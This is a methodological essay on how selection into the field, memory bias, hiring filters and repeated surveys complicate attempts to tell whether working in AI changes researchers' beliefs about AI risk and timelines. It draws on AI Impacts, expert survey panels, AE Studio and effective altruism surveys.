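Suppose a hundred students read the same book about AI risk, and the ten who find it most convincing join the field. These ten may be easier to persuade than the other ninety. If later news about AI also affects them more strongly, their views would have shifted more than other people's whatever job they took. In the numerical example, general news raised the non-entrants' estimate by 4 points. If the stayers reacted two and a half times as strongly to the same news, that reaction would explain their whole 10-point rise, and the field would have had no effect on them.

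They may also react to ordinary news like anyone else but be unusually open to what the field offers, perhaps because they enjoy long abstract arguments. Ghanem and colleagues study a similar choice, in which people sign up for a treatment when they expect to gain more from it than it costs them. Parallel trends can still hold in this case if the expected gains and costs are unrelated to how people would have changed without the treatment. The 6 points would then be a real effect of the field on the people who stayed in it.

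Even so, the effect might not extend to anyone else. Roth and colleagues point out that a difference-in-differences analysis estimates the average effect on those who received the treatment. Suppose a safety laboratory really had raised its own staff's estimates by 6 points. If a government sent sceptical computer scientists to work there for some years, their estimates might rise by 1 point, or fall.

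### How much selection can a gap contain?

Hardly anyone has asked future AI researchers for their views before they joined the field, so people have tried to estimate the size of the selection effect from today's opinions alone. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, one such attempt by AI Impacts, treats a person's view of AI timelines as the result of their knowledge of AI and other factors, such as general optimism, that are more or less independent of that knowledge. Optimists are more likely to go into AI. Within AI, people who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on building it, in the subfield called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Experts should therefore expect human-level AI sooner than randomly chosen people would if they were given the same knowledge.

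Selection in this sense is narrower than the entry term, which also counts early views that people had based on evidence.

To estimate the size of the bias, AI Impacts compared AGI researchers with other AI researchers, using public predictions collected for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median predicted date of 2033 for the AGI researchers and 2051 for the others, a gap of 18 years. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reports from the same data that about 85% of AGI researchers expected AI sooner than the median AI researcher did.

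These figures are rough. They come from 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers, all made since 2000. If someone said only that AI would exist by 2060, AI Impacts recorded 2060, even though the speaker might have expected it much sooner. The statements also span at least 12 years, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made theirs earlier. The gap also depends on which researchers we compare. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, it is about 5 years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least 60 years between the least optimistic.

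If we accept a gap of about two decades, we still need to know how much of it comes from selection. Grace lists two other explanations. AGI researchers may be too optimistic about their own projects, as people often are, or they may know something that others don't yet know. She considered whether the shapes of the two groups' distributions could distinguish the three explanations, and concluded that all three would produce similar shapes. She also found it hard to imagine that selection had no effect, which seems right, but that doesn't tell us how large the effect is.

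AI Impacts nevertheless offers an upper limit on the selection biases. It sees several reasons why AGI researchers might give earlier dates and few why they might give later ones, and concludes that the biases are "probably at most as large as the gaps". The gap is the combined effect of selection and every other difference between the groups, so selection can't exceed the gap if those other differences, taken together, make AGI researchers' dates earlier or have no effect.

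But everything else could add up to less than zero. Suppose AGI researchers entered their subfield expecting human-level AI 30 years sooner than other AI researchers did. After a decade of trying to build it, they found it harder than they had thought and added 12 years to their forecasts, while the other researchers' forecasts didn't change. The gap today would be 18 years, even though selection contributed 30. If the AGI researchers' faith in their own projects also made their forecasts 5 years earlier, the limit would fail only if experience made them more than 5 years later.

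AI Impacts limits the selection effect to the size of the gap, but concedes in brackets in the same sentence that "expertise could go either way". If so, the data don't rule out a selection effect larger than the gap. The 2023 survey found no link between years in the field and timelines, but this doesn't support the limit, because the survey did not follow AGI researchers as they gained experience.

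Even if two decades were a valid upper limit on the effect of selection, the actual effect could be much smaller, such as two years. Yet AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), which summarizes this work, says that selection for optimism probably accounts for "around two decades' difference" in median predictions. This attributes the whole gap to selection and none of it to knowledge or to over-optimism about one's own projects.

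AI Impacts also argues that most of the bias must lie with the AGI researchers because they are the smaller group. The arithmetic is sound: if they made up a tenth of the field and selection alone made their average predicted date 18 years earlier than everyone else's, their average would be 16.2 years earlier than the whole field's, and everyone else's would be only 1.8 years later. But the field's average is a fair standard only if the field as a whole is unbiased, and AI Impacts thinks that optimists are more likely to go into AI.

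The conclusion that experts expect human-level AI too early also assumes that well-informed people without the experts' optimism would get the date about right. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which counts against that conclusion. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* ranks the leaders of AI companies, an obviously optimistic group, "among the most right about recent progress", though it still considers them too optimistic.

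## Finding out what people believed before they entered

In the invented example, we split today's gap using everyone's estimate from before they joined. For real AI researchers, we have to get that estimate from an answer they gave at the time, something they published, or their memory.

The best source is a person's answer, given before entering the field, to a question that we can later ask them again in the same words. A survey of computing students would provide this if it included students who went on to other careers. If the survey were anonymous, students would have little to gain by sounding more worried or calmer about AI than they were. There are comparable studies of economists and soldiers.

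Application forms also date from before entry, but applicants may shade their answers to get the job. Suppose a safety organization asks how likely an AI catastrophe is, and an applicant who thinks the chance is 3% writes 15%. If two years later she has come to believe 15%, her two answers will match, and she will seem to have arrived with a view she acquired on the job.

The next source is dated public writing. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, set out his views on Anthropic about two weeks before he started work there, so anyone can compare them with what he writes later. He was speaking only for himself, but he showed the post to both employers' communications staff before publishing it. He had also spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder, on a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how bad it might be, so the post records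 what he thought before he joined the company but long after he entered the field. Most people who join AI companies publish nothing similar, and those who do probably have stronger views than the rest.

People's own memories are the least reliable source and the easiest to collect. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls joining the company in the winter of 2022–23. He was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI until one of Anthropic's co-founders told him that serious people in Washington were following AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov writes that, in retrospect, this was when he decided. He wrote down very little at the time and warns that emotionally intense moments are easier to remember. If someone had asked him that evening why he was joining, he might have given a different reason.

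### How memory distorts the estimate

Psychologists have found that people tend to misremember their past attitudes as closer to their current ones than they were. In *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes*, Gregory Markus (1986) used interviews with the same Americans in 1973 and 1982. In 1982 they gave their current positions on political issues and tried to recall their 1973 positions. Their recollections followed their 1982 views more closely than they followed their actual 1973 answers.

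Michael Ross (1989) proposed in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* that people seldom recall an old attitude directly. Instead, they start from what they think now and ask whether they have any reason to believe they have changed. They usually assume their attitudes haven't changed, so they remember their past attitudes as more like their current ones than they really were. Someone who sees herself as a convert may instead exaggerate the change.

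In the invented example, the people who stayed in the field went from 16% to 26%, and people who never entered went from 5% to 9%. Suppose we have no old records, and everyone's memory has drifted halfway from their old view to their present one. The stayers then recall 21% and the non-entrants 7%, so the two groups seem to have started 14 points apart instead of 11, and the part of the gap due to later change shrinks from 6 points to 3. In general, if memory drifts by a fraction m in both groups, we measure only (1 − m) of the gap due to later change and wrongly add the rest to the starting difference.

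Recall bias therefore exaggerates selection when the gap has grown since people entered and understates it when the gap has shrunk. In the earlier example, researchers entered their subfield expecting human-level AI 30 years sooner than their colleagues and now expect it 18 years sooner. The same halfway drift would make the starting gap look like 24 years.

The bias can also differ between groups. A safety researcher who has argued about her estimate for years may remember accurately where she began, while her sister, a dentist who has hardly thought about it, may mistakenly remember always believing what she believes now. If the stayers remember perfectly and the non-entrants remember no change, later change comes out at 10 points instead of 6, and selection looks smaller than it is. Researchers could correct for this by finding people in both groups whose old answers survive, asking them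 to recall those answers, and measuring the error in each group.

### Filters on belief

Even without records of individual beliefs, we can look at whether the way people enter the field favors those with certain views. Suppose that out of 1,000 qualified engineers, 200 are seriously worried about AI. A company known for caution attracts applications from 40% of the worried engineers and 10% of the others, which gives 80 applicants from each group. It then hires a quarter of the worried applicants and an eighth of the others, or 20 worried engineers and 10 others. Worried people were 20% of the engineers but are two-thirds of the new staff, even before they start work. Engineers' choices about whether to apply quadrupled the ratio of worried engineers to others, and the interviews then doubled it.

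Both filters seem to operate at Anthropic. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. This is evidence of self-selection, but Amodei has more reason than anyone to believe it. New employees may also tell him what he likes to hear.

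The interviews are better documented. Axios' *Scoop* on Anthropic's hiring, published in August 2026, reports that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated by the company. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might cost revenue, perhaps because the company suggests questions to its interviewers without fully scripting them. Candidates also have to describe a moral quandary they have faced. Someone on the anonymous workplace site Blind wrote that they had honestly said they wouldn't be happy with worthless stock, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

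These questions are about values rather than the probability of catastrophe, but they probably also select for people who believe in the danger, because a candidate who thinks it is imaginary has no reason to welcome losing her savings to avert it. They also select for people who can guess which answers the interviewers want. According to Axios, some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. To measure how strongly the questions select for belief, we would need to know what the rejected applicants believed, preferably from a survey that the interviewers never saw.

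Training programmes filter people earlier. MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, has looked for applicants with research experience, some knowledge of the alignment literature and a strong motivation to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A computer scientist who thinks those risks are negligible could meet the first two criteria but could not honestly claim to meet the third.

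Many safety researchers have also come through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reason, and that came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from EA. Such people had usually encountered the arguments about AI risk, and met others who believed them, before they applied for a job, so learning and socialization had already partly shaped the views they arrived with.

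Selection can also affect AI researchers in the opposite direction. Some people who worry about AI have urged one another to stay out of ordinary AI research to avoid speeding it up. If worried students follow this advice, the researchers who build AI will be less worried as a group, even though nobody has been reassured. The advice may have little effect, though, since safety researchers who answered a 2024 survey generally did not think that advancing AI was incompatible with making it safe.

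### Traits that people bring with them

AE Studio, a company that does its own research on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 active members of the effective altruism (EA) movement who did not work on technical alignment. It reported the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio did not ask respondents what they had believed before they entered the field, but it did measure their personality and moral values. These change slowly in adults, so differences in them are likely to predate entry.

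The alignment researchers were more prone to negative emotion, more open to new ideas, more conscientious and more extraverted than the general population. They also put unusually little weight on getting rewards sooner. AE Studio suggests that people who are more sensitive to bad outcomes may be drawn to work on preventing them. If so, some of the field's concern about AI comes from the kind of people who join the field.

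This explanation is less convincing because the EA members in the comparison group also scored higher than the general population on the same four traits, yet rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. Anxious, open-minded and conscientious people may well be drawn to efforts to improve the world, but these traits don't explain why they would choose AI risk over global health. Concern about AI could also cause the negative emotion, since someone who believes that AI may soon kill everyone has good reason to say she worries a lot.

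Within the field, a statistical model using only researchers' scores on tests of personality and values predicted their positions on alignment questions better than chance. How much a researcher valued liberty was the best predictor of support for a pause in AI development. This suggests that opinions about a pause don't follow from the evidence alone. But whether to pause AI is partly a question of values, so the result is weaker evidence about why researchers disagree over how likely a catastrophe is.

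The sample has several weaknesses. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on the discussion site LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Safety researchers who read neither site had little chance of taking part, so we can't use the survey to estimate what share of the field came through those communities. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30 and about nine in ten were men, so the general population is a poor comparison. One reader who quit the questionnaire halfway through guessed that the respondents were mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for over a year. This shows that most were real researchers, but they may still not have been typical of the field.

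Both groups were also wrong about their own members' opinions. The EA members expected their fellow members to rate AI risk and other threats to humanity's survival 4.43 out of 5 as a promising cause, but the actual average was 3.84. Most alignment researchers did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought their colleagues did. These mistakes could affect who enters the field, because a student who expects human-level AI in 2045 may never apply if she thinks everyone there expects it by 2029.

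In a comment on the survey, MATS reported that its applicants for summer 2024 favoured much the same kinds of research as the working researchers surveyed. Both groups preferred studying existing models to finding ways of controlling AI, and both were least keen on theory. People who had only applied to join the field already had these preferences, so daily work with colleagues is not needed to explain them. But the applicants had probably read what those researchers wrote, and they may have stated the interests they thought would get them a place.

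### When different people start to join

We can also test selection when the kind of people who join changes. Suppose a company's early staff arrived thinking the chance of an AI catastrophe was 30%, and recruits five years later arrive thinking it is 10%. If selection explains everything, the recruits' average estimate should still be about 10% after two years, apart from changes that also affect outsiders. If it has risen to 25% while outsiders' estimates have stayed the same, something happened inside the company. We would have to trace the recruits who left, because the average could also rise if the least worried ones resigned.

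Anthropic may be going through such a change. According to Fortune, it had 2,500 employees when it filed confidentially for its stock-market listing earlier in 2026. Fore puts the number at 5,300 by the beginning of December, so even if nobody left in between, more than half of the staff arrived after the filing. The average employee's stake was worth over $40 million when the shares first sold, which gives people a strong financial reason to work there whatever they think of AI risk.

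According to Axios, Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, but The Next Web traces the resulting stories to a single line from one source in an earlier Axios report. Nolan cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who say it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. None of these reports gives figures on what newer staff believe. Their reasons for joining don't show it either, since someone can take a job for the money and still think there is a 20% chance that AI ends in catastrophe.

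If many people now join for the money, they would be useful to study because, like Cohen, who went to Oxford because Europe sounded exciting, they would have chosen the place for reasons unrelated to what people there believe. If they later came to share the earlier staff's fears, we could not say that those fears had drawn them to the company. The culture interview makes such people harder to study because it tries to keep them out. Two former employees told Axios that the interview did not always include the question about the share price, and posts on Blind show that candidates were asked it in 2025. Early and recent recruits may therefore have been screened differently, as well as having different motives.

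Many recruits are also new only to the company, not to the field. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading AI companies as a closely connected system in which top researchers keep changing employers. Jacob Coxon, for example, came to Anthropic from OpenAI and resigned after four months because he thought the danger was too great. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on his resignation reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested. He plainly cared more about the risk than about the money, though we can't infer much about other recruits from one case. His departure also removed a worried person from the newest group of employees, which would make that group look less worried in a later poll.

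No one yet knows whether Anthropic's newer staff are coming to share the views of longer-serving staff, and finding out would require polling the same recruits at least twice.

AE Studio's EA sample provides the closest thing to a comparison of cohorts. When a reader asked whether more involved members cared more about AI risk, the company split the sample at various numbers of years in EA and found no significant difference at any cut-off in how promising people thought work on AI risk was. This is evidence against a large effect of time in the movement. But people who joined after the release of ChatGPT may have been more concerned when they joined than earlier members had been, which could have hidden a rise in concern among the earlier members.

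Sex is a simpler trait to follow, because working in AI safety doesn't change it. The ratio of male to female applicants to MATS fell from 4.6 in winter 2023–24 to 2.6 in summer 2024, so the share of women rose from about 18% to 28%. In AE Studio's survey, women in alignment research were slightly less inclined than men to see the problem as one of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. The survey included only about a dozen women, so this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the field's average opinion could shift as more women join, even if nobody changes their mind.

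### Who studies the arguments closely

Selection can also distort which arguments a field develops. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023), a forecaster, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10% but distrusted people who put it at 80%. He thought that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into finding arguments that it is not.

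One of his fellow forecasters compared this with Christian apologetics. People who find the case for Christianity absurd rarely spend their careers refuting it, so believers have better-prepared arguments and can sincerely feel that they win every debate. Similarly, an engineer who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance at one in a million will go back to her own work. Her objection may be weak, but nobody will know how good it could have become with five years of work.

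Suppose 1,000 people hear the basic argument and 100 find it convincing. If 20% of the convinced and 1% of the others go on to study the subject in depth, the field gains 20 believers and 9 sceptics. Believers then make up 69% of those who know the subject best, even though only 10% of the people who heard the argument believed it and further study changed nobody's mind. This could explain why the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey who had thought most about the subject were more worried. They could also have been more worried because careful thought led them to an alarming truth.

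Sempere adds that sceptics tend to meet the community one at a time. Each has a particular objection, and an experienced believer has an answer ready. The sceptic may then concede, even though the sceptics' combined objections might have outweighed the answers.

The main reply is that selection effects are everywhere and usually do little harm. People presumably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, because the longer ones are more cumbersome, but this doesn't stop anyone from judging whether a given sentence is true. When a debate has run for decades and both sides have plenty of advocates, selection normally means only that a reader has to search a little longer for the other side's case. An imbalance of effort also matters less as a debate matures. Even if ten times as much work goes into finding reasons to worry, the thousandth argument is much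 less likely than the tenth to contain something everyone has missed.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks selection alone makes the arguments worthless. A reader who has seen eight worrying arguments and two reassuring ones can look for the missing reassuring ones. But she can find them only if somebody has worked them out, and Sempere complains that few people have. One of his critics partly agrees, suggesting that people may have put more total effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, but that the effort was shallower, more like winning an argument at the water cooler than working on the question full-time.

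The reply is also less useful to someone who doesn't have time to assess the arguments and wants to know how much weight to give the specialists' agreement. That person needs to know how many people considered the case and were not persuaded, and how much they knew at the time. A survey of people who work on AI risk leaves them out, so someone would have to find the engineers who went back to their own work and pay a few of them to develop their objections properly.

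## Following the same people over time

We need to know both what people believed before they entered the field and how their views changed afterwards. The easiest way to guess how they changed is to compare junior and senior researchers in a single survey. If people with twenty years in the field worry less than people with two, perhaps experience reassures people.

### Why seniority can't stand in for time

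Such a difference could also come from who joined in earlier years or from who left, as could the slight decline in worry among senior researchers in the 2023 survey. Departures alone can produce a difference like this. Suppose that, of the researchers who entered the field in 2003, half initially put the risk of catastrophe at 16% and half at 4%, for an average of 10%. If four-fifths of the more worried half then left and everyone else stayed, the average today would be 6%, although nobody had changed their mind.

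Repeating the survey with a fresh sample each year helps less than one might expect. A researcher's answer could depend on how long she has been in the field, on the year of the survey, and on the year she entered. Statisticians call these age, period and cohort effects. Any two of the three numbers fix the third, because years in the field equal the survey year minus the entry year. If each has a straight-line effect, her estimate is a constant plus

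a × (years in the field) + p × (survey year) + c × (entry year).

Adding any number k to a, subtracting it from p and adding it to c leaves the formula's estimate unchanged for every researcher in every survey, because the changes add up to k × (years in the field − survey year + entry year), which is zero. For example, if the data fit an explanation in which each year of experience lowers a researcher's estimate by 0.2 points, they fit another equally well. In that one, experience does nothing, everyone's estimate falls by 0.2 points each calendar year, and each year's entrants are 0.2 points more worried than the previous year's. Bell (2019) warns in *Age Period Cohort analysis* that nobody can separate such straight-line effects without a strong assumption about at least one of them, and that methods which claim to do so contain hidden assumptions.

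A survey in which seniority makes no difference is also hard to interpret. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) found no significant link between machine-learning researchers' timelines and the number of years since their first degree. This could be because researchers' timelines don't change, or because they all change together. Suppose everyone in a field always thinks human-level AI is 40 years away. In a 2016 survey they would all say 2056, and in a 2026 survey they would all say 2066. Neither survey would show a difference between junior and senior researchers, even though each person who answered both had moved their forecast by ten years.

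A panel asks the same people the same questions more than once. Each person's year of entry stays fixed, so we can't mistake a difference between cohorts for a change of mind. But researchers also gain a year of experience with each calendar year, so a panel made up only of researchers can't separate the effect of being in the field from a period effect, such as the response to ChatGPT. Separating the two requires asking people outside the field the same questions at the same times.

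### The researchers of 2016, three years later

In late 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, the first in the series that Grace and colleagues continued in 2022 and 2023. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. As far as they knew, nobody had recontacted respondents to an AI forecasting survey before.

Between 2016 and 2019, the 49 researchers' combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. Three of those 14 years are just the passage of time, because a group that thought the date was 46 years away in both years would have said 2062 and then 2065. The other 11 years would be a real change of view, if the figures are reliable.

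The change in researchers' timelines was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also tested the two wordings of the question separately. Among people who gave probabilities, the p-value was 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if nothing had changed. Among those who gave numbers of years, it was 0.86. One low p-value out of two is weak evidence, particularly when the test on everyone found no significant change. The panel doesn't show that timelines lengthened, but it also doesn't support the idea that three more years in the field had shortened them.

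For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also surveyed researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2018. These 289 newly contacted people gave a date of 2060, while the whole 2016 sample, analysed in the same way, had given 2058. This similarity could reflect turnover, with newcomers' earlier dates offsetting the veterans' later ones.

However, the two groups forecast different milestones. The panel forecast when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which was the definition used in 2016. The new group forecast "human-level" machine intelligence, which only requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, regardless of cost. That should be easier to reach, so the new group might well have named a date later than 2060 for the original milestone, perhaps one close to the panel's.

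The 49 people were also not quite typical of the 2016 sample. Only 14% of those who replied in 2019 had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. Researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates, which may be why the 49 started at 2062 and the full sample at 2058. Comparing the full sample's 2058 with the panel's 2076 would show a shift of 18 years, but four of those years come from who replied.

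Forecasts of narrower achievements may also reflect turnover. For 13 of 18 tasks, the newly contacted researchers gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample had. For instance, they expected an AI system to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034 instead of 2059. The 41 panel members who answered such questions in both years showed no significant change overall, and with one of the two wordings they gave later dates than before. So the field's average forecast seems to have become earlier while its existing members' forecasts stayed the same or became later. But each task had fewer than ten matched pairs of answers. Zhang and colleagues had also changed the question, asking when each task would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. This stricter criterion could have made the panel's dates later even if its members were no less optimistic.

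The panel provides almost no information about risk. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019, but the 2019 figure combines the panel with the new respondents, so the drop doesn't show whether any individual became less worried.

A later round could show whether the panel's shift was the start of a trend or a fluke. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and giving them the questions they had answered before, but it doesn't report their answers. They replied in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Surveying the same people again today could show how researchers who had been in the field since at least 2016 responded to the developments since then.

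### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is larger and includes outsiders. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that returning to the same experts makes it possible to track how individuals revise their beliefs. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders, so not all of them are AI researchers as defined here.

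In the summer of 2025 panel members judged how much AI would have affected society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each person spread their probability across the levels, which gives an expected level for that person. They answered again in the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages:

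| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 people who completed both waves. The institute gives no such count for the public, so the public's two averages may come partly from different people.

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by slightly more than half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters are usually not AI specialists, and their careers didn't change during those nine months, so selection into AI work can't explain why their views changed. Pressure from colleagues in an AI laboratory can't explain it either, since few superforecasters have such colleagues. The most likely explanation is that they learned from public evidence about AI. If so, part of the gap between experts and careful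 outsiders in 2025 came from knowledge that the outsiders could acquire without joining the field.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, so superforecasters had more to correct than experts did. The public had about as much to correct as superforecasters but hardly changed its forecasts, perhaps because most people don't follow AI closely or aren't used to revising forecasts.

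Because the public changed little, the sign of the experts' difference-in-differences depends on the comparison group. The experts' later change is −0.19 relative to superforecasters, as if being an expert had held them back, but +0.13 relative to the public, because that gap widened from 0.68 to 0.81. Superforecasters are the better comparison for estimating what a well-informed outsider would have come to believe, and the public for estimating what an ordinary person would have come to believe in some other job. Most AI experts, though, would hardly have been ordinary members of the public.

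Repeated questioning could also have produced some of the convergence, because answering questions can change the people who answer them, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. A superforecaster who has spent months answering questions about AI has probably read far more about it than one who hasn't, so the panel's members may no longer resemble other superforecasters. The institute also publishes its results, so superforecasters could look up the experts' average and move towards it. This might be learning, if they thought the experts knew more, or socialization, if they disliked disagreeing with them.

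Deference probably doesn't explain the whole change, because on some questions the superforecasters came to expect faster progress than the experts did. In the 2026 wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for artificial general intelligence, 2047 instead of 2050. If they had only been copying the experts, they would have stopped at the experts' estimates. To measure conditioning directly, the institute could ask superforecasters who had never been on the panel the same question. If they also averaged about 7.9 in the spring of 2026, the monthly questions had made little difference.

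A higher number on this scale means a larger impact, whether good or bad, so the panel's rise from 7.86 to 8.06 is not evidence that experts became more afraid of AI.

### Changes that are only noise

Between the two waves, 74% of the 264 participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a point and 11% (about 29) fell by that much. A survey that used a new sample each time would have shown only a small rise in the average and missed nearly all of this movement.

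Some of the 74% counted as stable may still have changed their views. One point on the scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, and everyone could have moved up by 0.2 points and still counted as stable. Many experts did change their leading guess, and the share who gave the most probability to "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

The other 26% didn't necessarily change their minds either. People who spread probability over ten levels will not reproduce their answer exactly nine months later, even if their views haven't changed. Their answers depend partly on settled opinion and partly on what they read that morning or how carefully they did the sums.

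When we pick out people because their first answers were extreme, their later answers tend to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a group's average estimate of AI risk is 10%, and only 60% of the difference between a person's answer and that average carries over to the next survey. If the most worried members averaged 40% the first time, we should expect them to average 28% the second time (10 + 0.6 × 30). The least worried, who averaged 1%, should rise to 4.6%. Working in the field would seem to have made both groups more moderate, even though their averages changed only because unusual errors in the first answers did not recur.

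Regression to the mean could badly distort the results of a study of conversion that recruited only sceptics and waited to see how many became worried. Asking everyone the same question twice within a few weeks, before much could have happened, would show how much answers vary on their own. Researchers could then use the first answer to choose whom to follow and the second as the starting point for measuring change. The convergence between experts and superforecasters is not an example of regression to the mean, because the institute did not sort people into those groups by their answers, and random errors largely cancel out in a group's average.

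### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Surveys of different people can still show that researchers have changed their minds, if opinion shifts faster than the field's membership. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the year by which AI researchers collectively gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, though the question had not changed. In the previous six years, the forecast had moved only from 2061 to 2060. Grace and colleagues tested the later shift among people who received one of the two wordings and found it highly significant (p = 0.0001).

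Suppose a fifth of the researchers in the 2023 pool had replaced people who were in it the year before, and nobody else had changed their mind. To bring the average forward by 13 years, the newcomers would have had to name dates 65 years earlier than the people they replaced, such as 1995 instead of 2060. Even if half the pool had been new, the newcomers would have had to say 2034 where the people they replaced said 2060. This arithmetic is rough because the published date is the midpoint of an average of curves, not an average of dates. Still, turnover is very unlikely to explain most of the shift.

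The argument depends on the two samples being comparable. The 2022 survey went to people who had published at two conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. Where Grace and colleagues checked, people from the original two had much the same opinions as the full 2023 sample, so the extra venues probably didn't matter. A bigger worry is that different kinds of people may have chosen to answer each time. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and ChatGPT came out between the surveys. If it made researchers who expected powerful AI soon more willing to take the survey, the average forecast would have moved earlier without anyone changing their view. A panel would be less vulnerable to this because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones.

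Some of the other answers also changed in ways that are hard to believe. The forecast date for the full automation of all occupations went from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023. Because these averages can swing by decades in both directions, we should be cautious about the exact size of the 13-year shift, though its direction fits the events of that year.

Much of the shift may be a period effect, since GPT-4 and ChatGPT were available to everyone. But the shift shows that researchers already in the field can revise their timelines quickly, which selection at entry cannot explain. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports on a further survey from 2024, describes advanced AI in its headline as "sooner than we thought".

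Beliefs about risk did not change along with timelines. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and the mean rose only slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. On the broader question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. In 2023, two widely signed open letters warned of the dangers of AI. If public alarm among prominent colleagues were enough to raise researchers' estimates, we would expect to see a rise that year. A study that measures only timelines could therefore miss how beliefs about risk are changing, or get the direction wrong.

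Turnover could also explain more of the ten-point fall than of the 13-year shift. If a fifth of the pool were new and none of the newcomers answered 10% or more, the share would drop from 48% to about 38% even if no one else changed their answer. The newcomers probably didn't all answer below 10%, but they could have caused some of the fall.

### Changes of cause in effective altruism

Many AI safety researchers came to the field through effective altruism, so it helps to know whether people joined that movement because of AI or came to care about AI afterwards. In the 2019 EA Survey, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that 42% of respondents had changed the cause they focused on since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards improving the long-term future and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. This means about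 23% of all respondents had moved towards these causes after joining.

Selection into effective altruism does not explain these people's interest in catastrophic risk. But someone who joined to fight malaria and later took a job in AI safety would still count as already concerned about it when she entered the AI field.

These figures rely on people's memory of which cause they used to favour, so they probably understate the change. They also cover only people who were still in the movement in 2019. If those who stayed committed to global poverty lost interest as the movement's priorities shifted, and stopped answering its surveys, the figures would overstate how likely the original members were to switch causes.

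Later surveys have the same problem. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey first included them. Average ratings could rise because members changed their minds, because newcomers already cared about AI, or because people who didn't care about it left. The 2019 survey also found that more involved members tended to favour causes concerned with the long-term future, but Rethink Priorities cautioned against reading too much into that link. Involvement may change people's priorities, but people who already share the movement's priorities may also become more involved.

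### Following the people who leave

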